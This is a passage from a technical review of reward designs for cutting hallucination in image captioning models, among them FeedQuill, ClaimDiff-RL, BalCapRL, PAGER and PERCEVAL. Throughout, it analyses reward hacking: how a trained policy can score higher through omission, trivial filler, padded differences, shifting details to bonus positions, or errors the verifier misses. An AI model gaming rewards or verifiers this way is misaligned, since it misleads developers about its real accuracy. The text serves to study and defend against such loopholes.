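It is harder to tell how much of this improvement reflects better descriptions, because the paper gives neither caption length nor object coverage for the CHAIR test. If the few captions with hallucinated objects had about one each, the average caption mentioned only about two objects (5.1 / 2.6), which is sparse for a detailed description. The ablation also doesn't include CHAIR, so the precision reward alone might have produced most of the fall.

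The average score on a version of MMHal-Bench also rose, from 1.85 to 2.60. The paper describes this 40.5% relative increase as a 40.5% reduction in hallucination. As with LLaVA-RLHF, more informative answers could account for part of the increase.

FeedQuill's reward models also had far more training data than LLaVA-RLHF's, with 200,000 pairs compared to 10,000. FeedQuill's MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.05 to 2.60 as the number of pairs increased from 5,000 to 200,000. A developer with a small comparison set should therefore expect worse results from the same formula.

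### When a false claim still pays

FeedQuill's richness reward counts every claim, true or false. Suppose that c_p is the exact share of true claims and c_r is the number of claims divided by 10. The table compares a short, fully accurate caption with two longer ones.

| α | 5 claims, all true | 15 claims, 12 true | 15 claims, 8 true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
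| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 |

The short caption wins at an α of 0.1 and ties with the better long caption at 0.2. At 0.5 it loses to both long captions. Most readers would probably accept ranking the better long caption above the short one, because twelve true claims tell them more than five, but it is harder to defend ranking the caption with seven false claims above it.

Counting only true claims in c_r would help. At an α of 0.5, a 15-claim caption would then need at least 11 true claims, instead of 8, to beat the short one.

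The penalty for a false claim also shrinks as a caption grows. Adding one to a caption with ten true claims lowers c_p from 1.00 to 0.91, which outweighs the 0.05 points gained for richness. In a caption with 20 claims, 16 of them true, one more false claim lowers c_p by only 0.04, so the policy gains reward by adding it. The real reward models use their own scales, so an α of 0.5 in FeedQuill doesn't imply these exact trade-offs. A developer should test the summed reward on captions with known errors before training.

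### Rewarding correct objects directly

Nguyen and colleagues used PPO without a learned reward model. Their reward, the Object Consistency Score, is the F1 score of the objects named in a caption, measured against the image's labels. If an image has four labeled objects, a caption that names one of them and nothing else has 100% precision but an F1 of 40%. A caption that names three correctly and adds one that is absent has an F1 of 75%. A reward based only on precision would score the first caption higher.

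This reward produced the large drop in InstructBLIP's object hallucination described earlier. The method also reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object from 62.7% to 22.2%. On Visual Genome, whose images have more labeled objects, the share fell from 72.0% to 43.0% for InstructBLIP. Training adjusted a soft prompt, a short sequence of inputs placed before the instruction, while the model's own weights stayed frozen.

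F1 still rewards some bad guesses. If a caption names P objects, T of them correctly, and the image contains G, then F1 = 2T / (P + G). Naming another object that has probability q of being present raises the expected F1 whenever

q > F1 / 2

For the caption with an F1 of 75%, the threshold is 37.5%. Naming an object that has a 45% chance of being in the image therefore raises the expected score to about 77%, even though the guess will probably be wrong. A developer can raise the threshold by giving precision more weight than recall, but the model will then omit more objects that are present.

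Like CHAIR, the reward scores only object names. In the paper's example, the original model describes a skier and hallucinates a snowboarder, a crowd of spectators and a chairlift. The trained model leaves these out but ends with a "serene and focused atmosphere", a generic remark that the reward doesn't penalize. The main test measures the same kind of object errors as the reward, so the improvement on it may not extend to other hallucinations.

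### When hallucination falls because detail disappears

A reward can also punish hallucination so effectively that the policy stops describing the image in detail. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) compares claim-level rewards with two holistic rewards, in which the judge model Gemini 3 Pro gives each caption a single score from 0 to 10. For one of the holistic rewards, the judge also reads a reference caption. All the variants were trained with GRPO from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, after fine-tuning on captions that Gemini had written.

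Both holistic rewards quickly reduced hallucination, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more important facts. The effect was worse with the reward that had no reference caption, which also lowered the F1 for the number of objects from 44.1% to 31.1% on a separate captioning test. LLaVA-RLHF's policy had moved towards longer answers, so giving one score per answer can change length in either direction.

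The holistic judge's instructions may explain part of this result, because the judge was told to penalize hallucination more than omission. Training with the opposite instruction, or a neutral one, might have led to different captions. But the experiment does show a practical problem with the single score, which rose during training with no indication that the policy was raising it through omission.

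ClaimDiff-RL gives the judge a narrower task. The judge lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, checks each difference against the image, and records any error on either side. It rates false statements as most severe, then omissions, then matters of style. One version of the reward is

R = 1 − E / (W · D)

where D is the number of differences, E is the policy's total error weight, and W is the largest weight that one error can have. Another version compares the policy's errors with those in the reference. The weights set the exchange rate between falsehood and omission. The researchers tried three settings with the comparative version and counted errors on 160 images with human-written captions.

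| Weights for style, omission and falsehood | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Going from the first setting to the last removed 0.86 hallucinations per caption and added 0.43 missing facts, or about one omission for every two hallucinations avoided. Someone who relies on captions to read medicine labels would probably accept this, but someone searching a photo archive might not. A holistic score also involves a trade-off like this, but the developer can't see or adjust it.

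The policy can still raise R without correcting its errors. If two of four differences are severe errors, R is 0.5. If the policy then adds four safe details that the reference lacks, and the judge lists them as differences, D rises to 8 and R rises to 0.75, though both errors remain in the caption.

Vague wording is another way to avoid errors, so the reward falls by about 10% for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. This cut hedges from 1.75% to 0.89% of words but hardly changed hallucinations (from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption). The penalty is based on a list of phrases, including "possibly" and "hard to tell", regardless of what the image shows. A caption with justified hedges about several unreadable signs would lose reward, while one that confidently gave a wrong name would lose only what the judge deducts for the error. If overconfidence is a concern, it would be better to omit the penalty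 or apply it only where the judge finds clear visual evidence.

### Trivial claims and filler

A claim may be accurate but worthless. If a caption contains ten claims and two are false, adding ten obvious truths, such as "the sky is above the trees", raises precision from 80% to 90% without removing either error.

DeCapBench has a similar weakness in its coverage score. To avoid penalizing correct details that the human description lacks, it counts them in both the numerator and the denominator. A caption that matches 8 of 20 reference claims has 40% coverage. Adding ten true claims that the reference lacks, however trivial, raises coverage to (8 + 10) / (20 + 10), or 60%. Some of FeedQuill's gain on DeCapBench could therefore come from safe, obvious statements.

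Measuring coverage with questions makes it harder to raise the score by padding the caption. *A Glance Is All You Need* (Jain, Barkur and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage by whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions about an image from the caption alone. It compares its own method, SimLoss, with several others, including a PPO baseline in the style of FeedQuill. SimLoss, which also has a GRPO variant, trains the captioner's internal representation to match the image being captioned more closely than other images. Coverage was nearly the same for every method, and almost all the difference in F1 came from precision. This makes it doubtful that a large gain in claim counts always gives the reader more usable information.

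But questions are easy to exploit when they become the reward. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) tested their own captioner alongside a 3-billion-parameter CapRL captioner, which was trained to help another model answer questions. CaptionQA measures how well questions can be answered from captions. CapArena measures which captions are preferred in pairwise comparisons, and its scores can be negative.

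| Model | DeCapBench score | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL-3B | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |

CapRL was by far the best at supporting question answering, but its captions were three times as long as the original model's and did worse in the comparisons. BalCapRL improved on all three measures with a smaller increase in length.

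BalCapRL uses a variant of GRPO and three rewards: precision, coverage of a reference caption, and writing quality. Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are both true and "pointable", meaning that a person could point to the claim's subject in the picture. "The atmosphere is calm" isn't pointable, so adding filler like this lowers the reward. Coverage counts only claims in the reference, so trivial additions don't raise it. The writing reward drops to zero if the caption is much shorter or longer than the reference.

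Ordinary GRPO would add the three rewards before comparing captions. Assuming equal writing quality, a caption with 90% precision and 30% coverage would then get the same advantage as one with 60% for both. BalCapRL adjusts each reward for its own average and spread within the group before adding them, so a reward that varies a lot doesn't outweigh one that varies little. FeedQuill handled a similar scaling problem in PPO with the single constant α.

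On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Ye, Saveris and colleagues report a DeCapBench score of 36.6 for BalCapRL and 34.5 for FeedQuill. They measured the untrained model at 23.0, while FeedQuill's developers had measured it at 24.5. The 2.1-point lead doesn't establish that BalCapRL is better, because the two measurements of the same untrained model differ by 1.5 points and the two methods use different training data.

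The pointability rule doesn't exclude trivial objects, such as the sky. It may also discourage useful statements about what is absent. For the photograph of the parked motorcycle, "nobody is riding it" is the most helpful caption, but there is no rider to point to. A developer who uses this rule for questions as well as captions needs an exception for claims about absence.

### Rewards that depend on position

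Hu and colleagues designed their reward, PAGER, around the pattern they had found in long captions, with wrong details in the middle and filler at the end. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B using GRPO with the sum of four terms:

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Adds reward for each reference claim that the caption supports, and deducts for each one it contradicts |
| Middle | Adds a bonus for supported fine details in the second and third quarters |
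| End | Deducts for the share of generic sentences in the last quarter |
| Length | Deducts for text beyond a budget based on the number of reference claims |

An omitted claim receives neither a reward nor a penalty, so the policy doesn't have to guess at details it can't see. The position terms mostly worked as intended. With every sentence weighted equally, the share of contradicted sentences was 9.6 points higher in the middle of a caption than in the opening before training, and 3.6 points higher after. Without the middle bonus, the gap was 10.3 points. In the last quarter of captions, generic sentences fell from 41.2% to 32.9% and contradicted ones from 29.8% to 23.5%.

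A simpler reward, which gave claims more weight the later they appeared, reduced generic sentences further, to 30.7%. But 29.1% of sentences in the last quarter were contradicted, almost as many as before training. Encouraging more detail at the end of a caption apparently replaced some filler with errors.

The captions also became much longer. On one test set, average length rose from 257 to 412 tokens while facts per 100 tokens fell from 5.46 to 3.43. Multiplying the two gives about 14 facts per caption in both cases. On the other test set, the estimate rises from about 12 to 14. Still, PAGER's captions won 133 of 139 decided comparisons against the original model's on the first set. They may have been more accurate or better organized, but a preference for length could also explain part of the result.

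PAGER's verifier compares the caption with claims taken from a human description and doesn't use the image. If the description doesn't mention a shop's awning, the policy can call a blue awning green without contradicting any of the claims. The sentence also avoids the penalty at the end of the caption because it isn't generic. The policy can also exploit the middle bonus by moving a correct detail from the first quarter of the caption to the second, which earns more reward without telling the reader anything new.

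### Penalizing only the false words

All these methods reduce their claim judgments to one reward per answer, so a true sentence can still share the blame for a false one. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, apply the penalty to the words themselves. Their verifier, PERCEVAL, reads the image, question and answer and copies out any passages that conflict with the image. For each token in those passages, training changes the GRPO advantage A to

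A − α|A|

where α is now the strength of the penalty. Other tokens keep the original advantage. At the chosen α of 0.1, an advantage of +1 becomes +0.9 and an advantage of −1 becomes −1.1.

An invented detail in a successful answer therefore still receives 90% of the advantage it would otherwise get. Even at the maximum α of 1, its advantage would only fall to zero, so PERCEVAL reinforces the invented rug less but never penalizes it when the rest of the answer does well.

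The researchers applied this penalty only to training questions that depend mainly on perception. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on V*, a test of finding small objects in large images, was 80.1% with ordinary GRPO and 83.3% with an α of 0.1. At 0.3 it fell to 78.5%, perhaps because the flagged passages also include harmless words. V* has only 191 images, so these scores differ from the ordinary GRPO result by six and three questions, respectively. Results on several other benchmarks also improved, but the paper doesn't report a separate hallucination rate for the trained models.

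With PPO, a developer could penalize false claims more directly by deducting reward at the last token of each one. The deduction wouldn't affect later sentences, but it would affect the text before the claim until the value model learned to predict which passages lead to errors. Unlike PERCEVAL's adjustment, a large enough deduction could make the advantage of a false claim negative in an otherwise good answer.

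### The verifier's own errors

Splitting answers into claims makes checking easier, but training still depends on the verifier's accuracy. Suppose 10% of claims are false and a verifier classifies 90% of both true and false claims correctly. Out of 100 claims, it rejects nine false ones and nine true ones, so half of its penalties fall on accurate statements. The policy then learns to avoid mentioning whatever the verifier often misidentifies, which probably includes small text and distant objects.

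In the *ClaimDiff-RL* study, human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 labels from Gemini. Because they reviewed labels that Gemini had produced, this agreement rate is weak evidence of how many hallucinations it missed. Another experiment in the study suggests that Gemini misses more of them when it has no human-written caption for comparison. It found hallucinations in 111 of 160 captions when it had one, but in only 77 of the same captions when it didn't. This supports Fact-RLHF's approach of giving the reward model a caption, provided that the judge uses the caption as a guide to what to check and not as a complete account of the image.

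Training may also make the verifier less reliable. Gemini's hallucination counts had a correlation of 0.65 with GPT-5.2's on the fine-tuned model's captions, but only about 0.46 after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors were subtler. The policy may also have learned to make errors that Gemini, which supplied the reward, tends to miss. Human labels on the disputed claims would help separate the two explanations.

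A developer can look for loopholes before PPO by editing captions and comparing the rewards:

| Edit | What the reward should do | Problem if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Make one true detail false | Fall | The verifier misses that type of error |
| Delete an important true detail | Fall | The policy can gain by omission |
| Add several obvious truths | Hardly change | Trivial claims can hide false ones |
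| Add a false detail that the reference doesn't cover | Fall | The verifier relies too much on the reference |
| Split a sentence into three without adding information | Stay the same | The policy can gain by repeating itself |
| Replace a guess about unreadable text with an honest hedge | Rise | The reward favors unfounded certainty |

These tests can't cover every exploit that PPO will find, so checking has to continue during training. Min and colleagues looked for reward hacking by plotting the share of answers that PERCEVAL flagged. The share fell and then leveled off. They concluded that the policy was not hacking to a significant degree, because a policy that had learned to deceive the verifier would have kept lowering the share.

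That conclusion doesn't follow. A continuing fall in flags could mean that the answers really were improving, and errors that PERCEVAL doesn't detect could increase during a plateau. The flags come from the same verifier that guides training, so they can't be used to count the errors it misses.

A better test is to have people check a sample of the claims the verifier accepts. Suppose every claim the verifier rejects is false. Early in training it rejects 12% of claims, and people find that 5% of the accepted claims are false too. Later it rejects 8%, and 9% of the accepted claims are false. The rejection rate has fallen by a third, but the share of all claims that are false is still about 16%.
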